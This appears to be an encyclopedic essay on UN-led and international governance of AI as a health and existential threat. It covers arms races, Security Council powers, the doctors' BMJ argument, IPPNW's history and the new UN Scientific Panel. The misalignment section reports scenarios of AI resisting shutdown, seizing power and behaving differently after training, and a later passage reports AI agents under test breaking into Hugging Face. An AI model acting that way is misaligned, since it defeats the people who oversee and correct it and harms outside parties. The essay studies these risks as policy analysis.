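# International and UN-led governance of AI as a threat to health and survival, and the problem of an arms race

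## Advanced AI, existential risk, arms races and the legal powers of the UN

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, institutions and agreements through which states try to manage a technology whose effects cross their borders. Much of it deals with privacy, discrimination and access to the technology. Since 2023, states have also faced the question of whether the most capable AI systems could kill very large numbers of people, or everyone, and if so, whether they should limit these systems together. The governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit that year warned in their declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) contrasts this warning with the declaration's praise for AI's "enormous global opportunities".

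Some doctors, UN officials, researchers and AI developers think that states must act jointly. Their opponents reply that a global limit on AI would fail, or that it would give the lead to whichever rival ignored it. The two sides often use the same words for different things, so this section defines the terms first.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic that is much better at hacking than earlier models. The term excludes narrow AI such as AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier systems.

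The term "frontier AI" is awkward for lawyers because the systems it covers change as the technology advances. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold of size or computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Either definition is good enough for scientists, but a treaty needs a threshold that an inspector could check, and the usual candidate is training compute.

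Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of that report on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, so a developer who wants the model within a few months has to run tens of thousands of such chips together. Training compute appeals to regulators because a run of that size takes a building full of expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, which outsiders may be able to detect. But it is only a rough measure of danger, because it doesn't count the improvement developers can get by letting a finished model calculate for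 longer on each question.

A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Many companies keep their models closed, holding the file on their own servers and selling access. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model, and can retrain it for purposes that its developer would have refused to serve. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for an open-weight model and "maximum but currently insufficient" for a closed one. The report also gives the case for openness, which is that a poorer country can adapt an open-weight model to its own needs and keep sensitive data at home, and that no foreign supplier can switch the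 model off.

The success of any plan to restrain AI depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), the outcome of a conference with participants from 13 countries, reports estimates of 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that is right, a limit that covers only closed models would work for perhaps a year, because no government can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied.

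Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Such a system could take over the whole jobs of an accountant, a programmer and a translator with no more help than a new employee gets. Definitions vary, however. Bengio and colleagues require performance at or above the human level on "all or almost all cognitive tasks", and call such a system hypothetical. Casper and colleagues require only that it do "most cognitive work as well as humans", which they take to include most economically valuable remote work. A system could meet the second definition years before it met the first, so two experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may agree about the technology and differ only in their definitions.

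Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. AlphaFold already does something no biologist could do by hand, but only for proteins. A superintelligent system would have that kind of advantage in scientific research, military planning, persuasion and business at once. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the phrase may just mean present-day systems when it appears in an official American statement.

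An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. An engineered disease that killed everyone would be existential, as would a future in which people live on but AI systems run the world and nobody can ever take back control. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control scenario" for an event that might lead to such a future, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

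Official documents are often less precise than this. The World Internet Conference uses a single category of "catastrophic and existential risks", covering consequences that are widespread, hard to reverse and *potentially* a threat to long-term survival, and acknowledges that the conditions that could trigger them remain poorly understood. Someone can consistently believe in AI catastrophes and doubt AI extinction, so a merged category doesn't show which of the two a signatory has accepted.

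### Three races under one name

Commentators tend to speak of "the AI race" as though there were one. At least three separate contests go by that name.

Military competition is the contest between armed forces to use AI in weapons, targeting, intelligence and cyber operations. Its best-known product is the lethal autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks human targets without further human intervention. Much of this competition does not require frontier AI. For example, a drone can recognise a soldier using a fairly modest model. States have argued over lethal autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and, as Natorski notes, have struggled to agree. The civilian literature on military AI is thin. The World Internet Conference calls military AI an important part of the safety problem but leaves it out of its assessment.

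States also compete for a technological lead, meaning the best chips, data centres, researchers and models, whether or not these are used in weapons. They want economic strength and independence from other countries. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are part of this competition. The United Nations panel describes computing power within a country's own borders as increasingly necessary for "autonomy, leverage and national security", which helps explain why even middle powers now want their own data centres.

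Firms also compete commercially for customers, investors and staff. Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the panel, so decisions about safeguards and release dates mostly fall to businesses with competitors. Revenue from frontier models rose by over 400% in a year, according to Casper and colleagues. The fear is of a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes each firm to cut safety precautions a little further. The standard example is a company that drops a month of testing because a competitor launches next week. This race can happen between two firms in the same city, and would continue even if every foreign rival disappeared.

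An AI arms race here means competition in which rivals speed up AI development or military use because they fear that the other will get ahead. The rivals can be states or companies, and the remedies differ. A government can use the law to hold all its own companies to the same limits. It has no such power over a foreign company or army, so it needs some kind of agreement with the other state. In practice, commercial and military competition overlap, because a model sold to accountants may also be able to find vulnerabilities in an enemy's networks. Governments then come to treat the developer's success as a national asset.

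### What each part of the UN can legally do

The UN is made up of several bodies, and its founding treaty, the United Nations Charter of 1945, gives them very unequal powers. Most of them cannot order a state to do anything. People who call for "the UN" to control AI overlook these differences.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss nearly any question and make recommendations on it, which require a two-thirds majority if they concern international peace and security. Its resolutions generally do not bind states, even those that voted for them, but they carry political weight, and many treaty negotiations have begun with one. The Assembly must refer any question of peace and security that calls for action to the Security Council, and it may not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is dealing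 with unless the Council asks. The Assembly has authority over the UN's own affairs, so it sets the budget and can create subsidiary bodies. In August 2025 it established the Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence about AI but has no power over AI developers.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on every member. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members have agreed to carry out its decisions. The Council has fifteen members, of which five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Before it issues binding orders on security, it must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then decide on measures short of force, such as interrupting trade and communications, and may authorise military action if those prove inadequate. The Charter does not list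 what counts as a threat to the peace, so on a broad reading the Council could apply the phrase to a dangerous AI project and order states to stop it.

The Security Council could do so only if none of its five permanent members vetoed the decision. The Charter requires nine votes for any decision beyond procedure, including the "concurring votes of the permanent members", though by long practice a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision. When the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement of a dispute, a member that is party to the dispute must abstain. This rule does not apply to coercive measures, so a permanent member can veto an order aimed at itself.

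Article 2(7) of the UN Charter is another obstacle, because it bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". A government could well claim that this covers a company training a model on its soil. The only exception is for enforcement measures by the Security Council, which any permanent member can veto.

Specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), have their own founding treaties and members. Under the WHO's constitution, its assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member state except those that opt out in time. This power is unusually strong, but the constitution limits it to a short list of health subjects, including quarantine, diagnostic procedures and the safety of medicines. Nothing on the list clearly covers the training of a general-purpose AI model. The WHO can advise on that subject and propose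 a convention, but the convention would bind only the states that accept it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for many proposed AI agencies, is formally a related body rather than a specialised agency. It has its own statute and reports to the UN. Its inspectors work under agreements with the states they inspect. If they find a violation, the agency can report it to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. Article 59 of the Charter provides for the UN to start negotiations on new specialised agencies. This gives an AI agency a legal route, but states would have to negotiate its terms and none would have to join.

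The remaining option is a treaty, which can include anything states are willing to accept, such as inspections, bans and penalties. A treaty binds only the states that join it, normally by ratifying it, and they usually then have to pass national laws before the rules apply to their companies. Natorski (2025) found that international commitments on AI were mostly soft law, meaning promises without legal force, with the European Union's AI Act as the prominent exception. He also observed that companies and campaigners attended many of the talks, but states kept control of the decisions.

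These rules matter so much because frontier developers are mainly in two states that both hold a veto. American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations panel. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, while the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China 15%. Both counts are rough, because "notable" is a looser class than "frontier" and the cluster data omit secret clusters. The Security Council therefore cannot order American or Chinese developers to stop if either government vetoes the order. Even if the General Assembly condemned them by 191 votes to 2, neither would have to obey. A treaty without them would bind mostly countries with little frontier AI to restrain. The other members cannot abolish the veto,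 since an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members. Other states' leverage is largely outside the UN, in the supply chain, where ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan each hold 80% or more of the world market for a step in making advanced chips. That may be enough to slow the two leaders down, but it gives nobody the legal power to command them.

### The positions and what divides them

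The debate over what to do includes five positions. A group of doctors holds that advanced AI threatens both survival and the social determinants of health, which are the non-medical conditions that keep people well, such as work, income, security and political freedom. UN officials and many governments want AI governed in forums open to every state, because the results will affect every state. Some researchers and campaigners want a treaty and an agency with the power to inspect developers and forbid dangerous work. Some versions of this proposal include a moratorium, an agreed halt that lasts until stated conditions are met. Others would begin with an agreement among the few states and companies that build frontier AI. Opponents of global restraint think it is safer to stay ahead of rivals and deter them.

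These camps disagree about how strong the evidence is that AI threatens health and survival, and about whether competition makes it irrational for anyone to hold back. They also disagree about whether the parties to an agreement could verify compliance without relying on trust, and about what earlier attempts at international restraint, such as those over nuclear weapons, achieved.

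## The doctors' case: AI as a threat to health and survival

Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues made the doctors' case in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (BMJ Global Health, 2023). Of the five authors, Ruth Mitchell chaired the board of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' disarmament movement, and Carlos Umaña was its co-president. David McCoy worked at the United Nations University, a UN research body, but all five wrote for themselves, not for the UN.

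They argued that people can misuse narrow AI (systems for particular tasks) in ways that damage the social determinants of health and, separately, that AGI able to improve itself could end human existence. They ran no experiments, and their publisher, BMJ Group, classed the article as "Analysis; Opinion" in *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*. They combined findings from several fields into causal arguments, and some steps in those arguments are much better supported than others.

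Some of their examples are also weak. One, which newspapers such as the Taipei Times (2023) repeated, was an "AI-driven" pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, leading doctors to undertreat them. Oximeters do make this error, but they can make it without AI, because an ordinary oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and skin pigment interferes with the reading. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) gives a stronger example. A commercial algorithm in the American health system used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because the system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how many Black patients needed extra help.

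### How misused AI could cause illness

The doctors begin with manipulation. AI can sort enormous collections of personal data, which lets a campaign or government aim messages at the people most likely to fall for them, and convincing fakes make this worse. The doctors argue that people then stop trusting each other and their institutions, and that society divides and, in the worst case, turns violent. Political violence clearly harms health, but the evidence that AI pushes societies toward it is much thinner.

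BMJ Group lists the paper's examples as the Kenyan elections of 2013 and 2017, the US election of 2016 and the French election of 2017. None shows that AI changed a result. Cambridge Analytica, the British consultancy at the centre of the Kenyan and American cases, boasted of its influence to undercover reporters posing as clients, but it made such claims to win business. Britain's data regulator later found that it had mostly used commonly available methods. In France, hackers published emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the vote, and he won with 66%. Fakes have become far more convincing since then, so the paper's warning may yet prove right.

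Their other worry about personal data is that governments can use it to watch and control people directly. They cite China's Social Credit System, which they describe as combining facial recognition with analysis of people's transactions, movements, police records and relationships. This description is closer to the system's reputation abroad than to how it works. The Chinese government published its plan in 2014, and the system is now a patchwork of blacklists, regulatory files on companies and local pilot schemes, a few of which gave residents points. There is no single national score for each citizen. The system does coerce people, since someone who defies a court judgment can lose the right to buy a plane ticket, but much of it is ordinary record-keeping. Xinjiang would have been a better example, because police there did combine camera networks with other personal data to pick out people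 for questioning and detention. The doctors add that at least 75 other countries are expanding AI surveillance, which shows how widely the technology has spread but not how it has affected anyone's health.

Fewer steps link autonomous weapons to harm to health, because harm is the weapon's purpose. The authors warn that manufacturers could mass-produce such weapons cheaply, fit them to small drones and set them to kill "at an industrial scale". The components already exist, and UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a data link to an operator, although they did not establish that one had killed anybody on its own. Armies already kill very large numbers of people with artillery and piloted drones, and how many more would die if weapons did not need an operator is conjecture. Any increase would most likely come from attacks by groups that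 have money but few trained soldiers, but nobody has good figures on that.

The third harm is loss of work, on which doctors have data. In passages reprinted by Common Dreams, an American progressive news site, the article associates unemployment with heavier drinking, drug use, excess weight, depression and a higher risk of suicide. An association alone would prove little, because ill people are more likely to lose their jobs. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) addressed this problem by following Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs, where a whole firm shrank regardless of anyone's health. Among the men, death rates in the following year were 50% to 100% higher than expected, which is strong evidence that losing a job can cause death.

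It is uncertain how many jobs AI will take, and when. Federspiel and colleagues relied on estimates that ran from tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over a decade, a range wide enough to cover both a bad recession and a transformation of society. Armitage cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116. The same survey gave a 50% chance by 2047 of what he calls AGI, which its organisers defined as machines that outperform people at every task. The gap of almost seventy years is hard to explain, because machines that were better at every task should also be better at every job. The respondents were probably reacting to the wording, and both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

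The evidence on the harm of unemployment may also not apply to a world without work, because researchers measured that harm in societies where most other people had jobs and losing one meant losing income and status. The effect could be smaller if nobody had to work and everyone had enough money, or larger if the economy had no use for most people and governments let them become poor. The doctors concede that they don't know how people would respond to a world without work.

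These harms also differ in how much they need international action. A government can soften unemployment with taxes, benefits and retraining, and can protect its citizens from its own surveillance by changing its laws. But a state that gives up its weapons unilaterally is still exposed to other states' weapons. The article's best-documented link, between unemployment and ill health, therefore gives the least support to global governance.

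### Self-improving AGI and the call for a halt

The doctors' argument about AGI starts from developers' stated aim of building machines more intelligent than people. Such a machine could rewrite its own code and become more capable. If its owners connected it to the internet, and through that to vehicles, robots and weapons, it could harm or subjugate people "whether deliberately or not". The doctors conclude that this potential "is real and has to be considered".

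That conclusion is modest, and a demand to halt research needs more than a possibility. To justify a halt, the article relies on the precautionary principle, the rule that society should act before it has proof when a harm could be grave and irreversible. Doctors know this reasoning from drug regulation, which keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. But waiting can also do harm. Common Dreams quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a critic of a separate open letter calling for a pause, on the "tremendous benefits" for medicine, education and energy. If a pause delays a cure by five years, people will die who could have been saved. An advocate of precaution can answer that extinction, unlike a late cure, allows no recovery. That answer works only if the chance of extinction is more than negligible, and the article doesn't try to estimate that chance.

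The benefits lost to a halt depend on what it covers. In their abstract, Federspiel and colleagues call for a ban on "certain types and applications" of AI and a moratorium on self-improving AGI, but BMJ Group told journalists that the researchers wanted a moratorium on "AI research". A halt on AI research would stop a hospital from developing a better cancer scan, which a halt on self-improving AGI would allow. The narrower halt would have been difficult to apply, because self-improving AGI did not exist in 2023 and a regulator would have had to decide which existing projects counted as steps towards it. The article contains no test for this, such as a limit on training compute.

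The authors also wrote that prevention would require "international agreement and cooperation" and the avoidance of a "mutually destructive AI 'arms race'". They wanted decisions to be free of conflicts of interest and corporate lobbying. They asked little of the UN in particular. They noted that it still had no legally binding instrument on AI, which implies that they wanted one, but they did not say which UN body should draft it, who would inspect developers, or what would happen if the United States or China refused.

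Faerron Guzmán (2024) went a little further in *Global health in the age of AI*, proposing a Global AI Treaty modelled on the pandemic accord then under negotiation. The treaty would ban the worst uses (such as autonomous weapons), regulate others (such as mass surveillance), and hold companies as well as states to account. His main concerns, however, were fairness, transparency and access for poorer countries, and he did not propose limiting how capable AI systems could become.

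### Armitage on misuse and misalignment

In 2025, Richard Armitage, a British general practitioner, gave the argument a clearer structure by dividing the threats from AGI into misuse, where people use a system to do harm, and misalignment, where the system pursues goals in ways its makers did not want.

The misuses Armitage describes are cyberattacks that alter patients' records or interfere with monitoring equipment, disinformation that persuades people to refuse vaccines, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these requires AGI, so this half of his argument holds even if AGI is never built. It is also more urgent than he made it. He classed the chatbots of 2025 as narrow AI with "little or no autonomy", but scientific assessments now treat their successors as general-purpose systems, and at least one is already very good at hacking.

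His examples of misalignment are medical. An AGI told to improve maternal health might sterilise women by force, because preventing pregnancy would prevent deaths in childbirth. Another might control infectious disease by quarantining everyone permanently. A machine could understand what people want without caring about it, just as a tax lawyer can know what parliament meant by a law and still look for a loophole. This is the usual answer to sceptics who argue that a machine clever enough to run such a programme would understand that nobody wanted it.

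Armitage then describes how people might lose control of AI. Acquiring power, resisting shutdown, or behaving well in training and differently afterwards could help a system achieve almost any goal. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what might wipe humanity out, includes much the same scenario, in which an AI indifferent to human survival alters the Earth's environment.

The weakest step in Armitage's argument is his claim about how fast AI would improve. He thinks AGI would "likely" improve itself so quickly that superintelligence would follow, but the need for new chips and slow experiments may still delay a program that can rewrite its own code. Armitage (2025) was even more confident in *Artificial general intelligence*, an earlier essay for general practitioners, where he wrote that a superintelligence would "almost certainly" disable its own off switch. He wisely left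 that claim out of the journal article, since he had no evidence for such high odds.

In the journal article, Armitage also calls for doctors and public health workers to form a coalition modelled on IPPNW. Its members would study how automation affects mental health, assess the danger of AI-assisted pathogens and explain the work of AI safety researchers to politicians. They would also use their professional contacts abroad to help states cooperate.

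### What IPPNW did, and what it changed

Doctors had campaigned against nuclear weapons before IPPNW existed. Around 1960, researchers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found high levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests. Their findings helped persuade President Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty banning tests above ground. But the superpowers kept building warheads, and in 1980 the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and the Soviet cardiologist Yevgeniy Chazov founded IPPNW with several colleagues.

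IPPNW's central message was that medicine would be useless after a nuclear war because hospitals would be destroyed, most doctors would be dead, and burn patients alone would outnumber the country's specialist beds. The organization held joint congresses, briefed politicians, and in 1982 arranged for American and Soviet doctors to discuss the subject frankly on Soviet television. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

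IPPNW's influence on events is harder to establish. Lown urged a halt to nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union halted its own for about eighteen months from August 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev later wrote that no serious politician could disregard the doctors' conclusions, which shows that the movement had access to a leader who took it seriously. But Gorbachev also had a troubled economy and strong reasons to spend less on weapons, so nobody can say how much he would have done without the doctors. The world's stock of warheads kept growing until about 1986, six years after IPPNW began. In 2007 IPPNW launched the campaign that led to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The doctors seem to have changed what people knew and helped Gorbachev take steps he had other reasons to take.

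A doctors' coalition on AI would start with fewer advantages than the campaign against nuclear weapons had. Doctors could describe nuclear war because they had treated survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they could measure fallout in children's teeth. No doctor has treated a patient injured by a superintelligence. Governments also owned the warheads, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. Even with those advantages, IPPNW's cross-border membership exposed it to political attack. Chazov had signed a 1973 letter denouncing the Soviet dissident Andrei Sakharov, and critics of the Nobel award used it to call the movement a tool of Moscow. A group of American and Chinese doctors should expect similar accusations.

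### The WHO's narrower concern

The World Health Organization has focused on the risks of AI tools in health care. In June 2023, a month after the BMJ Global Health article, its journal published *Artificial intelligence for global health*, an editorial by seven WHO staff (Pujari, Reis et al., 2023). They worried about biased training data, leaks of patients' information, chatbots that give wrong medical answers in an authoritative tone, and companies that release products before anyone has tested them properly. They wanted regulators to oversee health tools and international agencies to form a joint initiative on AI for health. They did not mention extinction or a moratorium, and they asked readers to allow for the "sensationalism of the news cycle" and study the risks "dispassionately and empirically".

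The WHO's formal guidance also focuses on AI used in health. Its 2021 document on ethics sets out principles such as protecting patients' autonomy and making someone accountable for errors. Further guidance in 2024 dealt with large general-purpose models, but mainly as tools for diagnosis, paperwork, medical training and drug research. This guidance can help a ministry decide whether a hospital may buy a triage program, but it is little help in deciding whether anyone should be allowed to train a superintelligence.

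The WHO's choice of subject reflects its limited legal powers and should not be read as a rejection of the doctors' warning. The organisation has never published an assessment of extinction risk to compare with the paper by Federspiel and colleagues.

### Whether the health framing adds anything

Calling AI a health threat could add evidence, expertise or simply the authority of a trusted profession. It depends on the threat.

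Treating AI as a health threat adds evidence about unemployment, because epidemiologists have spent decades measuring what job loss does to people. It also adds expertise on engineered disease, since public health workers know how outbreaks spread and how quickly a health service can fall apart, though whether AI actually helps people make pathogens has to be tested separately. It adds almost nothing on loss of control, where Armitage cites AI researchers and philosophers such as Stuart Russell, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. They may well be right, but a doctor who repeats their claims has not independently confirmed them.

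Repetition can also introduce mistakes. Faerron Guzmán wrote that in "a recent Stanford poll" a third of AI experts thought misuse of AI could cause a "nuclear-like catastrophe". Stanford reported the poll in its annual AI Index, but other researchers conducted it. They asked specialists in language processing whether decisions by AI systems could cause a disaster on that scale, not whether misuse could.

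Armitage openly counts doctors' "high public trust" among the things they would bring, along with their experience of explaining risks to frightened people. This is a good reason for doctors to speak, provided they say which claims rest on their own field. People will trust them less if they use their standing to support predictions they can't assess. Faerron Guzmán makes the more practical argument that global health professionals have long experience of treaties, such as the WHO's tobacco convention, and can draw on their failures as well as their successes. That experience would be useful even to someone who completely rejected the extinction argument.

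The framing has continued to spread. In the editorial *Superintelligence*, Magnavita (2026), an Italian specialist in occupational health, describes a choice between international caution and a race in which every country and company ignores safety to get ahead. He cites Armitage on misuse and misalignment, but he writes best on his own subject, which is who will pay for and benefit from the technology. For example, small firms can't afford the health programmes of large ones.

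### The charge of distraction

Many critics think that talk of extinction does harm. They argue that public attention is limited, and that discussing hypothetical superintelligence takes ministers' time away from algorithms that are denying people treatment now. They add that such talk suits AI companies, because the possibility of destroying the world makes their products sound powerful, and because rules about future systems don't affect current profits. The journal Nature took this side in a June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

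The charge that talk of extinction crowds out other harms doesn't fit the doctors' article well, because most of the harms it describes come from narrow AI. But some headlines about the article did crowd those harms out. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) put extinction in its headline, and BMJ Group's press release put the same phrase above its account of jobs and surveillance.

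Defenders reply that the two sets of harms often have the same remedies. Independent testing before release, a duty to report accidents and legal liability for developers would protect a patient from a biased algorithm and also help to catch a dangerous frontier model. Concern about one set of harms also need not reduce concern about the other, just as people who begin to worry about climate change do not usually stop caring about dirty air.

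Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that last point in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that, among ordinary readers, worry about catastrophe doesn't displace worry about present harms. It doesn't settle whether attention to catastrophe takes money away from present harms in a ministry or research council, where the budget is fixed.

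## The case for governance open to all states through the UN

The doctors wanted an international agreement but did not say who should negotiate it. UN officials and many governments without frontier AI developers think every state should take part, because the results will affect every state.

Their first reason is that AI can easily do harm in a country that had nothing to do with building it. At a summit in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, considered what should happen if an AI company's agent hacked a Barbadian bank. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports her view that the company should have to pay, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. A similar break-in had already happened that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face,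 an outside company that hosts AI models.

A poor country would find such an attack much harder to deal with. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said in UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

The second reason is consent. Nobody in Barbados votes for the American or Chinese officials who could stop a dangerous model, or sits on the board of the company that releases it. Barbadians therefore bear a risk that other people chose for them. Other forums do little to correct this. In 2024, the UN's advisers compared seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none.

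Including every state also has a practical benefit, which might persuade someone who doesn't care about fairness. If open-weight models keep following the frontier closely, a dangerous capability will soon be available in every country. An agreement between the US and China might delay this, but it wouldn't help Kenya notice that someone in Nairobi was misusing a model. Kenya needs its own testers and investigators to do that, and a way to learn what other countries have found.

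These arguments make a strong case that every state should have a voice, but they don't show that a forum of 193 states can control a handful of companies. That depends on the powers states have given the forum.

### From the Advisory Body to the August 2025 resolution

Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended seven measures: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange where standards bodies could coordinate their work, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund for countries without computing power, a framework for sharing data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

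The UN's Advisory Body considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet. It wrote that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Anyone who thinks the events of 2026 meet this rough condition can cite the UN's own advisers in support of an agency.

In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the Advisory Body with moving the discussion from principles to institutions. Their organisation had urged the Advisory Body to propose an international panel, so they are not neutral, but events over the next two years support their claim.

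The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote in September 2024, over Russian objections. The Compact is a non-binding political agreement on internet access, data, online safety and AI. In its AI section, states promised to create the panel and the dialogue, and asked the Secretary-General for ideas for funding training and equipment through voluntary contributions. The advisers had wanted a dedicated fund, which would have been a much stronger measure.

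On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and limited both to non-military AI. Excluding military AI probably made agreement easier, and the resolution passed without a vote, according to UN General Assembly records. But the exclusion also prevents both bodies from dealing with the contest between armed forces, where fear of a rival is strongest.

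The Assembly also gave the new bodies very little money. The Secretariat has to support them "within existing resources", and anything more must come from donations by states, companies and foundations. The UN has to make these donations public.

### The Scientific Panel

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they write one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. They review existing research and do not run experiments or inspect companies. The resolution requires the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe what happens when governments leave testing to developers, but may not tell governments to stop.

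After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members for the Panel. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. The Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had let the Assembly create the Panel without a vote six months earlier, but its delegate now called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

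The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report's central finding, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026), was that AI is advancing far faster than governments' ability to regulate it. Guterres later summed this up as guardrails "trailing capabilities".

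The Panel was more hopeful about what AI could do for science, health care, farming and education. But it warned that these benefits would not reach everyone unless governments invested in infrastructure and skills, as Media Rights Agenda reports in *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* (2026). Hickok and colleagues highlight the Panel's evidence of human rights violations, growing harms to women and children, and weakening democratic institutions.

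None of this was new to specialists, and the Panel's mandate did not require new discoveries. The report is valuable because a government without AI experts can now use an assessment that neither a company nor a rival state wrote. Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Quebec, reports that the co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline for all governments. An annual report is slow for this subject, but the Panel can also speak out between reports, as it did on 21 September, when it warned after the attack on Hugging Face that safeguards were "unravelling".

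That value depends on whether governments believe the Panel is independent. Guterres called it "fully independent" at the launch (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, disputes this.

The rules give some support to each side. The limits on nationality and employer stop any one country or company from dominating the Panel, and candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. But members may keep the interests they disclose, and governments can nominate candidates. The resolution obliges the UN to publish donations but not these disclosures. Members who serve "in a personal capacity" take no instructions, but they may still have ties to a government or company.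 The simplest improvement would be to publish every declaration of interest.

Bengio's position raises a different difficulty because he also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the two assessments are not entirely independent when they agree about frontier risks. In September he also urged governments to establish binding international rules, while co-chairing a panel that may not prescribe policy. He is entitled to do both, and few people know the evidence better, but combining the roles makes it easier for governments already inclined to dismiss the Panel to do so.

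### The Global Dialogue of July 2026

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments attend along with companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Panel presents its report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

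Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI. He presumably meant meetings devoted to AI, since every UN member belongs to the General Assembly, which had been adopting resolutions on AI since 2024. This was still the first such meeting where a great many governments could speak, which supports the claim that the UN reaches countries other forums miss.

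The Dialogue produced less than its attendance might suggest. Under the resolution, its two co-chairs summarise it in their own name, and states do not negotiate a joint text. At the Dialogue, Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a scheme for companies to disclose AI's environmental impact, a network of training centres and a global fund. These may do some good, but none limits what developers are allowed to build.

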